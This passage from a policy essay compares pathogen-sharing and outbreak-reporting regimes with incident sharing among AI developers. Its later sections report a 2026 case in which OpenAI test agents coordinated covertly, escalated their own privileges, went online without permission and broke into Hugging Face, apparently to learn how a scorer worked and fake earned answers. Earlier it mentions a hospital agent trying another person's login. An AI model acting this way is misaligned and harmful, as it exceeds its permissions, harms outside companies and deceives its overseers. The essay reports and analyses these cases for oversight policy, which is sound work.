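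Companies that use GISRS also pay an annual partnership contribution, and WHO sets each company's share according to its sales of seasonal flu products. WHO spends the money on laboratories, surveillance and planning, and keeps some in reserve for a pandemic. Morich and colleagues report that companies have paid $355 million since 2012, or 97% of what WHO expected. The yearly total was about $28 million before rising to $33.7 million from 2025. The new total is under 0.4% of the seasonal flu vaccine market, which Morich and colleagues put at $9 billion in 2025.

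Such regular payments are unusual. Under a treaty on sharing crop seeds, users pay a share of the profits from new varieties, and they contributed only $0.8 million in 16 years. Payments are easier to collect under the flu framework because its companies sell vaccines every year. A company working on a disease that has not yet caused an outbreak may have no sales.

The promised vaccines are less certain than the money. Morich and colleagues found that the "standard" contracts vary and come with confidential term sheets. Some also contain broad force majeure clauses, which excuse a company from its obligations for events beyond its control, and some of these clauses count pandemic influenza as such an event. A company might then be excused from supplying vaccines during a pandemic, the emergency for which WHO obtained the promise. Knowledge Ecology International (2023), which campaigns for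 access to medicines, adds that no vaccine manufacturer had offered to license its technology, a step that would let poorer countries make their own doses.

The contracts also cover only physical material, and *Navigating the policy landscape* confirms that this excludes genetic sequence data. This gap matters more each year. A company that can design a vaccine from a published sequence may never need to ask GISRS for the virus.

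*Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind in public health. It does work for raising money and signing contracts, but nobody knows whether the vaccines would arrive, because there has been no flu pandemic since the framework was adopted in 2011.

### Sharing sequences through GISAID

Governments have several reasons to withhold sequences as well as viruses. *Data, disease and diplomacy* lists the economic damage of being named as the source of an outbreak, the commercial value of the data, and the fear that the resulting medicines will cost too much. GISAID, a database that opened in 2008 partly in response to the dispute over H5N1, is meant to reduce the risk of sharing by attaching conditions to it.

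Anyone can download sequences anonymously from older public archives such as GenBank, but GISAID users must register under their own names. They must also agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and not share the data with people who have not registered. Contributors keep their rights in what they upload. These terms protect a laboratory in Jakarta from having a better-funded team publish the laboratory's results first. The terms do not require anyone to sell Indonesia a vaccine, which was the country's main demand in 2007.

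Many laboratories found the terms acceptable. Chinese scientists posted early genomes of the COVID-19 virus on GISAID in January 2020, and the database later collected more than 15 million sequences of it.

The conditions also let GISAID's managers exclude people. In March 2023 they suspended several scientists who had analysed data posted by a Chinese team. The data came from a Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. GISAID said the scientists had broken its rules on working with contributors, but the scientists said they had contacted the Chinese team. They regained access. An investigation by *Science* that spring described other researchers who had lost access without a clear explanation. It also raised doubts about who oversaw the organisation. A database that restricts access needs an independent way to settle such disputes, because otherwise contributors and users depend on the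 goodwill of whoever runs it.

### The US withdrawal and the pathogen annex

The United States has been one of the network's main supporters. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has long hosted a Collaborating Centre in Atlanta. Countries that received CDC flu funding supplied about 71% of the specimens that WHO's experts considered when recommending vaccines. According to the US government, its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026.

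Some cooperation survived President Trump's order to withdraw from WHO, at least at first. CDC scientists joined the February 2025 vaccine meeting by video. Earlier cuts also provide some evidence that laboratories can keep going with less money. The CDC had reduced its flu funding per country by about 75% over ten years, and the number of specimens tested did not fall. But those cuts were gradual, and the CDC worked with WHO throughout.

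Meanwhile, the US government has been arranging its own access to pathogens. Morich and colleagues counted 15 bilateral agreements by January 2026 that offered developing countries aid and commercial deals in exchange for samples and outbreak data. *A Closer Look* (Patnaik, 2026) collects the clauses on specimens from the published agreements with African countries. Some experts worry that a country that depends on such a deal will be less free to share through WHO.

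WHO's members are trying to extend the exchange of access for benefits to pathogens other than flu. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing for later, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished. *Beyond frictionless access* (Shao, 2026) notes that the agreement already sets a target for WHO to have access to 20% of real-time production during a pandemic emergency, about twice what the flu contracts provide.

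A bloc of about 100 low- and middle-income countries wants guaranteed vaccines and medicines in return for sharing pathogens quickly. Richer countries mostly prefer flexible commitments and open access to sequences. South Centre (2026) objected in February that the draft text made pathogen sharing binding but benefit sharing voluntary. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year.

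Two proposals for sharing pathogen data were under discussion by July, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). Under the African countries' federated model, if a Kenyan laboratory sequenced an unknown virus, the data would stay on a server in Kenya or its region. A German company would need an access agreement with the server's operator and a contract with WHO before using the data. The European Union's hybrid model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different conditions for different kinds of access. The EU and other industrialised countries argue that requiring strict contracts from the earliest stage would slow research and lead companies to get pathogens elsewhere.

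Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, also thinks that control over pathogens gives countries little leverage, since a company can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. Love would impose the duty when a government authorises or buys the finished product, because a manufacturer cannot avoid that step. This would be easier to enforce, but the governments with the largest markets are often those that prefer voluntary commitments. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that Pakistan's delegate gave the opposing view in November: "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back."

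Negotiators had still not agreed by the end of that round on 13 November, when WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new goal. They have not yet decided whether the annex will cover flu at all. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a draft that leaves the exclusion of influenza viruses open for further consultation.

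### What an AI developer could share

AI developers have not agreed on an equivalent of a virus sample. The hospital agent, for example, tried to sign in to the prescription system with someone else's account. Its developer could send competitors a written description of the failure, the transcript, or a test built around a mock hospital system.

The description of an incident corresponds to a case report. The developer can write it in an hour and leave out anything private, but competitors must rely on the developer's explanation. If the developer wrongly blames a confusing instruction, competitors receive the same wrong explanation. With the transcript, they can look for a different cause and search their own logs for similar behaviour. But someone must first remove patients' names and passwords, which may also remove the detail that explains the failure.

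The test is the closest equivalent to a live virus. If a competitor runs its agent through the mock hospital 1,000 times and the agent tries another person's account in 12 of them, the competitor can change the model and measure again. Even if the agent never failed in 1,000 independent runs, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 in 1,000, and it might behave differently in a real hospital. Companies would also have to keep some versions of the test out of training, or their agents could learn to pass it while still trying other people's accounts elsewhere.

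Some tests would be dangerous to share widely, because a jailbreak that works on many models helps attackers as well as developers checking their own models. Developers could copy the flu framework by using one contract for network members and a stricter one for outsiders. But a test is a computer file, so it would be as hard to control as the genetic sequences that the flu contracts don't cover. GISAID's practice of requiring users to identify themselves and accept conditions of use is therefore probably a better model for AI than contracts tied to a physical sample, provided that someone independent hears complaints about access.

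A contributor could most easily get other companies' tests in return. This exchange would be simpler than the one between Indonesia and the vaccine makers, because every frontier developer has failures to report and models to check. The contributor could also learn how other models did on its test, which would help it tell whether the fault came from its own training or from something the models share. A company that looks hard for failures would still give more than it received. Whether the exchange would be worthwhile depends on the company's other incentives, including what its rivals could do with the information.

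Smaller AI developers may have few tests to offer. Morich and colleagues suggest that companies could pay an annual fee for unlimited access to pathogen data, and a similar fee would let smaller developers take part.

Customers could make the same complaint as Indonesia. The hospital may have to release its logs and admit that an agent tried to get into its prescription system, while the developers use the resulting test to improve products they sell back to it. One way to repay the hospital, modeled on the partnership contribution, is for large developers to pay into a fund that helps customers monitor the agents they use. The seed treaty's record suggests that the fund should charge a fixed amount each year instead of waiting for a share of future profits.

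## Do countries report outbreaks on time?

Countries often report outbreaks late, and the longest delay usually comes before anyone recognises the outbreak. A disease can cross borders because doctors didn't detect it, a government didn't tell anyone, or other governments didn't act on what they heard. The 24-hour deadline in the International Health Regulations (IHR) only affects how quickly a government tells WHO.

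### How long outbreaks go unnoticed

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) measured reporting delays in 347 outbreaks. The study took the outbreaks from WHO's bulletin, Disease Outbreak News, and left out single cases, food poisoning, laboratory accidents and diseases that were already common in the area. It then searched three systems that collect news and informal reports for the dates when the first patient fell ill, someone discovered the outbreak and the public first heard of it. The median delay from the first illness was 20 days to discovery, 32 days to the first public report, 36 days to laboratory confirmation and 49 days to WHO's bulletin.

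Their work extended a 2010 study by Chan and colleagues, which found median delays of 23 and 32 days for outbreaks up to 2009. Delays shrank in both studies, but progress slowed in the later years. Chan and colleagues estimated that the time to discovery improved by 7.3% a year and the time to a public report by 6.2%. Over the longer period, the estimates were 5.5% and 2.5%. In MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*, a researcher from the 2010 study put the median time to discovery at 30 days in 1996 and 14 days in 2008. Until 2007, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days, but none in the sample did after that.

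The time taken to discover an outbreak varied widely by location. The median was 5 days in the Western Pacific and 27 days in Africa. It was also 5 days in the countries that had climbed furthest in the United Nations' ranking of income, schooling and life expectancy, and 26 days in those that had fallen furthest. This suggests that weak clinics and laboratories, rather than secrecy, cause many late reports.

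The sample probably makes governments look more open than they are, because it includes only outbreaks that WHO eventually announced and so misses any that a government successfully hid. The study also tracks public reports rather than confidential notifications, so a government that told WHO on day 5 and the public on day 30 looks as slow as one that told nobody until day 30. Talwar and Kirk (2026), in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, note that it is much less clear which events reach national focal points and how officials decide whether to notify WHO.

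### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021, health researchers proposed the 7-1-7 target, which sets a deadline for each stage of dealing with an outbreak. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days after it emerges and tell the responsible public health authority within one more day. The authority should then complete seven early steps within another seven days, including sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and warning the community.

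In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) worked with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to check whether 41 events from 2018 to 2022 met the target. Thailand later applied the target more widely, and *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events there from January 2024 to June 2025.

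| Stage | Five countries | Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| Met all three targets | 27% | 50% |

The two columns cannot be fairly compared because officials in the five countries chose events that represented their main risks and had good records, while Thailand assessed every event that met its national criteria. In both columns, a substantial minority of events missed the one-day target for notification, even though notifying may require only a phone call.

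In the five countries, health workers usually reported an event on the day they detected it: the median time to notification was zero days, and the longest was 24. Delays in notification arose most often in the district, state and provincial offices between the clinic and the national government. Detection times varied much more, from the same day to 157 days. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not know the signs of the disease or did not suspect it.

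The 7-1-7 target is stricter than the IHR about how long an outbreak can go unnoticed. In the invented pneumonia outbreak, the government met every IHR deadline, but the country would have missed the seven-day target because the hospital recognised the pattern only on day 10. But 7-1-7 only measures how fast an authority inside the country is notified, so a health ministry could meet all three targets without ever telling WHO.

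About 3% of the Thai events occurred in hotels, and none of those met the full target. Hotels have a commercial reason to keep an outbreak quiet, but guests may also have gone home before anyone connected their illnesses, and the figures don't show which explanation is right. Thai officials did much better with diseases the country classes as dangerous, notifying 95% of those events on time. A short list of diseases everyone knows to be urgent may therefore speed up reporting, although detection of the same diseases was slower than average.

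### Whether officials agree on what to report

Between November 2009 and January 2010, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested how 142 national focal points used the IHR decision instrument (*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, 2011). They asked the focal points which of ten invented events a country should notify to WHO. Seven public health experts judged the same events independently, and an answer counted as correct if at least five of the experts gave it.

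Of the ten events, the experts considered five notifiable and four not, and could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. The median focal point would have notified four of the first five, but also two of the four that the experts would have left out. Focal points largely agreed about obvious dangers, such as a pneumonia that had killed health workers, but split almost evenly over events such as a moderate rise in dengue cases. They found the question about international spread particularly hard to answer, because the instrument does not define a "significant" risk.

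About 64% of focal points also failed at least once to follow the rule that an event is notifiable if it meets two criteria. Across all assessments, focal points found that the event met at least two criteria 71% of the time but called it notifiable only 66% of the time.

Over-reporting does little harm while WHO receives few notifications, and it is safer than under-reporting. But answering a questionnaire is easier than reporting a real outbreak, which can damage tourism. Haustein and colleagues point out that respondents may have felt it was more acceptable to report unnecessarily than to stay silent. They also cite a WHO audit from the same period that found focal points were not yet a major source of early information. If officials can recognise a notifiable event on paper but WHO seldom hears from them first, the flowchart is probably not the main problem.

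A later survey suggests that limited authority and concern about the consequences may delay reporting more than a lack of expertise does. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) collected answers from 121 of the 196 focal points in October and November 2019, just before COVID-19. Nearly all said they had the expertise to discuss an event with WHO. But over 35% needed clearance from other ministries or agencies before they could notify it, and 41% said that a lack of authority affected how promptly they reported. As other factors, 53% cited concern about what WHO would do with the information, 40% their country's image, and 33% tourism or trade.

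Most of the focal points, 69%, said they usually notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that an event was notifiable. Another 28% said they usually took 48 to 72 hours, which misses the 24-hour deadline. Only 5% admitted ever deciding not to notify WHO of a potential emergency, and one of them gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The true share may be higher, since officials were reporting their own breaches to researchers working for WHO.

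The same pressures affect local reporting. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a study of field epidemiologists, found political and bureaucratic obstacles as well as shortages of staff and laboratory tests.

### Five outbreaks compared

The table gives the main dates for five well-known outbreaks. The "first sign" is the earliest one investigators later found. In most cases, nobody recognised it as important at the time.

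| Outbreak | First sign | When WHO learned of it | International action | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 16 November 2002 | 11 February 2003, when China confirmed it | 12 March 2003: WHO's global alert | Telling |
| H1N1 influenza | 18 March 2009 | Mid-April from Mexico, 18 April from the United States | 25 April 2009: emergency declared | Detecting |
| Ebola in West Africa | Late December 2013 | By 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014: emergency declared | Detecting, then acting |
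| COVID-19 | Early December 2019 | 31 December 2019, from a public statement | 30 January 2020: emergency declared | Telling, then acting |
| Omicron variant | 9 November 2021 | 24 November 2021 | 26 November 2021: WHO names it a variant of concern | Acting |

**SARS.** WHO had an early hint of the outbreak, but the Chinese government did not confirm it until WHO asked a second time. According to *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025), a Canadian system that scans online news picked up signs of a possible flu outbreak in southern China on 27 November 2002. WHO asked for more information, and the Chinese government dismissed the request. WHO asked again on 10 February, after Hong Kong media reported an epidemic of unusual pneumonia. The government then confirmed about 300 cases and five deaths, but said the outbreak was under control. Later that month, an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou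 to Hong Kong and passed the virus to international travellers. SARS eventually infected more than 8,000 people.

Until the 2005 revision of the IHR, the rules did not allow WHO to warn other countries about an outbreak that the affected government would not confirm.

The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic was the first major test of the revised rules, and governments mostly followed them. According to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, Mexican surveillance systems detected an unusual amount of flu-like illness on 18 March. Discussions began on 11 April, and Mexico notified PAHO a few days later. The United States reported two infected children in California on 18 April.

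In the month before that, the main difficulty was recognizing the outbreak. The flu season was ending, and none of the early findings in either country looked exceptional by itself. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* estimates that faster testing of the Californian samples might have brought the global alert forward by a week. By then the virus had spread through Mexico and the United States, helped by Easter travel, so an earlier alert would probably not have contained it.

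WHO (2011) is the official review of how the IHR worked in the pandemic. According to PAHO's summary, it concluded that the IHR had helped the world prepare, but that many countries still lacked the required surveillance and response capacities and the world was not ready for a severe pandemic. The review committee also noted signs that focal points were not yet providing early information promptly, and that some countries seemed to set a high threshold for notifying WHO.

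The first known patient in the West African Ebola epidemic, a small boy in a Guinean village, fell ill in late December 2013. Local health workers noticed deaths in January but did not suspect Ebola, which had not caused a known outbreak in the region before. A laboratory in France identified the virus in March, and Guinea notified WHO almost immediately. This was about 12 weeks after the first case, roughly as long as China took to report SARS after its first case. A notification deadline might have helped with SARS, but it could not have helped in Guinea because the government did not know the outbreak was Ebola.

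WHO itself then delayed. Its Director-General declared an international emergency on 8 August, more than four months after the notification, when the epidemic had already spread through three countries. In 2015, an independent panel that WHO had appointed to review its response concluded that this delay was unjustifiable. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* finds that the later reviews were unanimously critical. Some suggested that better preparation and a faster, more coordinated response could have prevented most of the epidemic's 11,000 deaths.

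**COVID-19.** Doctors in Wuhan alerted local health authorities to a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 27 December 2019. WHO heard about it on 31 December, when its staff found a statement on the city health commission's website and its scanning software picked up a report on ProMED, an expert-run outbreak mailing list. WHO asked the Chinese government for verification on 1 January. The government replied on 3 January, after the IHR's 24-hour deadline, with information about 44 patients.

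China responded to COVID-19 much faster than it had to SARS, but the most important facts came later. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the first public genome appeared only on 11 January. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of the pandemic in 2021, therefore had reason to criticise how slowly information had travelled.

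The panel was at least as critical of what followed. It thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited instead of preparing. Those governments had received the warning, so a stricter reporting rule would not have helped them.

**Omicron.** Laboratories in South Africa and Botswana found the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November, 15 days after the earliest known sample was taken. This was the fastest of the five reports. WHO named Omicron a variant of concern on 26 November. It didn't need to declare an international emergency because one was already in force for COVID-19. Other countries responded to the report by closing their borders to travellers from southern Africa.

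### Outbreaks in 2026

An epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola disease, shows that formal reporting can continue while health workers miss many patients. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 2,124 confirmed cases by 15 July, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). Ten weeks later, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) put the number at 7,890, and 48% of those patients had died. By mid-November, WHO (2026) counted more than 11,000 reported cases and 5,400 deaths in eight provinces.

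Governments kept passing information to WHO throughout this period. Germany, for instance, reported a case in an American aid worker who had been medically evacuated there. But many Congolese patients died at home or elsewhere in their communities, which WHO took as a sign of continued trouble finding cases in time. Other countries learn of an outbreak through international notification, but local staff still have to find each new chain of infection.

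A smaller incident in Russia raised the opposite concern, that the authorities might know more than they had said. Patnaik's *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia* (2026) presented a laboratory worker's death from severe pneumonia as a test of the IHR. Think Global Health's *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting* argued that the case, in the Siberian city of Irkutsk, exposed weaknesses in international law. The IHR do not make every case of pneumonic plague notifiable, so a government that judges a single case to be contained could stay silent without clearly breaking the rules, and outsiders could not easily check its judgement.

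### When a report brings a travel ban

Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries on 25 November 2021, a day after South Africa's report and before WHO had named the variant Omicron. The United States and the European Union announced restrictions the next day, and dozens of other countries also restricted travel. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for having laboratories good enough to find the variant early. Dutch health officials then found Omicron in swabs from 19 and 23 November, which showed that it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it, but the Netherlands did not face comparable bans.

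Earlier outbreaks had led to similar measures. The panel that reviewed the Ebola response found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other restrictions that WHO had not recommended. *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks* concludes that government decisions only partly explain why travel to the affected countries stopped, because companies and other organisations also made their own choices. A rule that binds only governments would not have prevented those choices, such as a private airline's decision to stop flying to Liberia.

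Researchers disagree about whether border restrictions protect the countries that impose them. Worsnop argues in *International Border Restrictions During COVID-19 as Global Health Security Theatre* that governments often disrupt the economy with measures that do not stop the disease. Ge cites research that found restrictions effective early in an outbreak. Both may be right, since a ban might work against a disease still confined to one place. It was unlikely to work against Omicron, which had already spread beyond southern Africa. But even a useful ban harms the country that reported the outbreak, and other governments can see that.

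*The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) examines WHO's part in this. The IHR are supposed to limit the spread of disease without unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but the information WHO gives governments about an outbreak can prompt them to close their borders.

There is evidence that fear of such costs delays reports. *Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) analysed how quickly outbreaks were reported from 1996 to 2014 and found that governments reported late partly because they were unwilling to report, as well as because they were unable to. If so, building more laboratories would solve only part of the problem. Some figures from Kluberg and colleagues fit this explanation. In the least democratic quarter of their sample, the median outbreak took 10 days to discover and 32.5 days to become public. In the most democratic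 quarter, it took 17 days to discover but 23 to become public. But Kluberg and colleagues found no consistent trend across all four groups, so these figures are only suggestive.

A history of meningitis reporting in Africa provides more direct evidence, because the consequences of reporting changed twice. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford. Saudi officials reportedly paid particular attention to travellers from countries with meningitis, so a government that reported cases could make the journey harder for its citizens. Reporting began to bring a reward in 1996, when an international group started supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

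Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, compared the share of 54 African countries that reported any meningitis in each period. After the Saudi requirement, the share fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Once the vaccine was available, it rose by about six points a year. The same countries' measles reporting didn't follow a similar pattern, so a general change in health services is a less likely explanation.

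The fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the group of countries with frequent large epidemics. Countries in the belt could hardly claim to have no cases, whereas a country with a history of small outbreaks could stay silent and be believed. The rise after 1996 is less clear evidence of the reward's effect, because WHO also standardised how countries counted meningitis around then. That change should have mattered most inside the belt, but the rise was larger outside it. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that an observational study like theirs cannot prove cause and effect.

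This finding matters for the IHR, which require countries to report outbreaks but provide no fund to compensate them for the resulting losses. Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* argues for a new funding mechanism to encourage early reporting. It would have to pay quickly, since countries began closing their borders within a day of Omicron being reported.

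### What WHO learns from other sources

WHO has long estimated that more than 60% of its initial outbreak reports come from unofficial sources, including journalists, aid workers, doctors and systems built to find early signs. On ProMED, experts check reports from local observers, the media and officials before circulating them. A Canadian system that searches online news in nine languages detected SARS, and HealthMap, which is largely automated, sorts reports by disease and place. In the outbreaks that Kluberg and colleagues studied, a WHO report was the first public one only about a third of the time.

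Informal reports are fast but hard to interpret. The scanning system flagged the outbreak in southern China 11 days after the first known SARS case and 76 days before the Chinese government confirmed it. But the system had found what looked like influenza, which is common in late November. To learn that this was a new disease, WHO needed hospital records and laboratory results that only the government could provide. Outside sources can help WHO decide what to ask a government, but WHO usually still needs the government's answer.

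Unofficial reports of an outbreak do seem to make governments more likely to respond. China confirmed the SARS outbreak one day after WHO's second request, and answered WHO's request about Wuhan within two days. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) argued that WHO's access to unofficial information gives governments less reason to hide an outbreak, because they can no longer expect to keep it secret. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* (McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues, 2014) found that countries with wider internet use and a freer press had shorter reporting delays. Such countries also tend to be richer and to have better hospitals, which may explain part of the difference.

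Ge tested whether governments became more forthcoming after a reform let WHO publish information without their consent. Ge used 2,874 bulletins about outbreaks in 151 countries and compared countries by how far their United Nations votes diverged from those of the United States. Ge reasons that governments on poor terms with the US and its allies can expect harsher bans and less help, so they had the most reason to conceal outbreaks under the old rules. After the reform, concealing an outbreak protected them less because WHO could announce it anyway.

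The number of bulletins about these countries did rise relative to the others, while distance from China or Russia made no difference. This is the best evidence that the power to publish changes what governments do, but it has two weaknesses. WHO could have issued more bulletins after the reform even if governments behaved as before, although the result held when Ge removed bulletins that gave no sign of official cooperation. The estimated effect also depended heavily on the statistical method, and more than quadrupled when Ge allowed each country to have its own long-term trend.

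### How much credit the rules deserve

Almost every country accepted the revised IHR at the same time, so researchers have no comparable group of countries without the rules. Researchers can compare the years before and after the rules took effect in June 2007, but those years also brought better laboratories, mobile phones, online news and the memory of SARS.

Kluberg and colleagues found that on any given day, an undiscovered outbreak was about 1.8 times as likely to be discovered after the rules took effect in June 2007 as before. But when they repeated the calculation with June of other years as the dividing line, the ratio was largest for 2005, at about 2.0. If the rules had caused the improvement when they took effect, the ratio should have been largest for 2007.

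Governments adopted the revised rules in May 2005, so some may have started to improve their surveillance before they had to. The timing also fits a reaction to SARS or the spread of the internet. The results for public reporting are harder to reconcile with a large effect of the rules, because the time from the start of an outbreak to the first public report did not change significantly after 2007. A duty to notify should do more to make governments report outbreaks than to help doctors recognise a disease.

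We can more confidently credit the rules for the channels that governments used. In 2009, Mexico and the United States already had focal points and an agreed standard for what to report. Without these channels, the two countries might have taken longer to realise that they were seeing the same virus. Almost 75% of the focal points in the 2019 survey said they sometimes or often contacted their counterparts in other countries directly. South Africa's network of sequencing laboratories probably did more than any deadline to speed up its report of Omicron.

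Researchers have also not established how much health improves when outbreaks are detected sooner. The 2010 study's co-author who commented for MDedge thought the benefit made intuitive sense but said no evidence yet proved it. The benefit probably depends on the disease. A week's notice would have made little difference to H1N1, but Ebola spreads more slowly, and health workers can often stop it by isolating patients and tracing their contacts.

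Legislators will have the same difficulty judging whether a reporting duty for AI developers works unless someone starts measuring before the duty takes effect. They would need to know when each failure happened, when staff noticed it and when they told anyone else. Researchers could reconstruct the equivalent dates for outbreaks because patients and doctors outside the government had left records, but the only records of a failure inside a company may be the company's own.

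## How did the AI failures of 2026 come to light?

Developers rarely caught the serious AI failures of 2026 while they were happening. In the best-documented case, a company announced that its systems had been broken into, and four days later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, learned that its own agents had done it. Other incidents surfaced because developers searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure, and one became public only when a newspaper asked about it. Most of the dates come from the companies themselves, and outside investigators have checked only a few of them.

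### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had set up the test environment to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

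According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in training needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in an internal service that supplies software packages, asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until agents that should have been working separately were using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were going online without permission.

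On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. They had not yet discovered that agents had given themselves administrator rights over the service the day before.

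The agents kept going, and late on 4 July their activity knocked the service offline. Responders investigated the outage on 5 July and found that agents had taken control of the service. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the software, about a flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

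OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know at this point that the message board existed. Yet one team had seen it in use around 26 May, and responders had come across it again on 27 June. Outbreak reports can similarly stall between the clinic and the national government.

By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on its production systems, copied credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe.

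OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack because of a separate attack. On 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure and set off an alert, and responders began stopping the tests that day. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face staff had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the address of an OpenAI server in their own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI before OpenAI did.

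The notification delay depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but this was eight weeks after one of its teams had seen agents online without permission.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Staff who receive an alert now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. On 27 June, staff let a run continue without knowing how much control the agents already had.

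### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine what its agents had done. The investigators were two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report.

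The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They talked to nine researchers and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

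The two reports explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the test. METR found that many agents had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the required answers. These agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make it look as if they had earned those answers. A competitor that had read only OpenAI's version might search its own records for stolen answers and miss agents that were tampering with the evidence of how they got their answers.

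OpenAI set the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with METR, mostly about what the agents did and why. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards or its handling of the incident. The decision of 27 June therefore fell within the investigation's dates but outside its questions. The public has only OpenAI's own account of who saw what in May and June and why the tests continued.

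The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 selected transcripts, and supplied a much fuller set only after they pointed out the gaps in two drafts. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

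The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the analysis. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also say that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. That worry is reasonable while such investigations happen only by invitation, but it is also a reason to want some investigations that don't require an invitation.

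### The Australian Medicare portal

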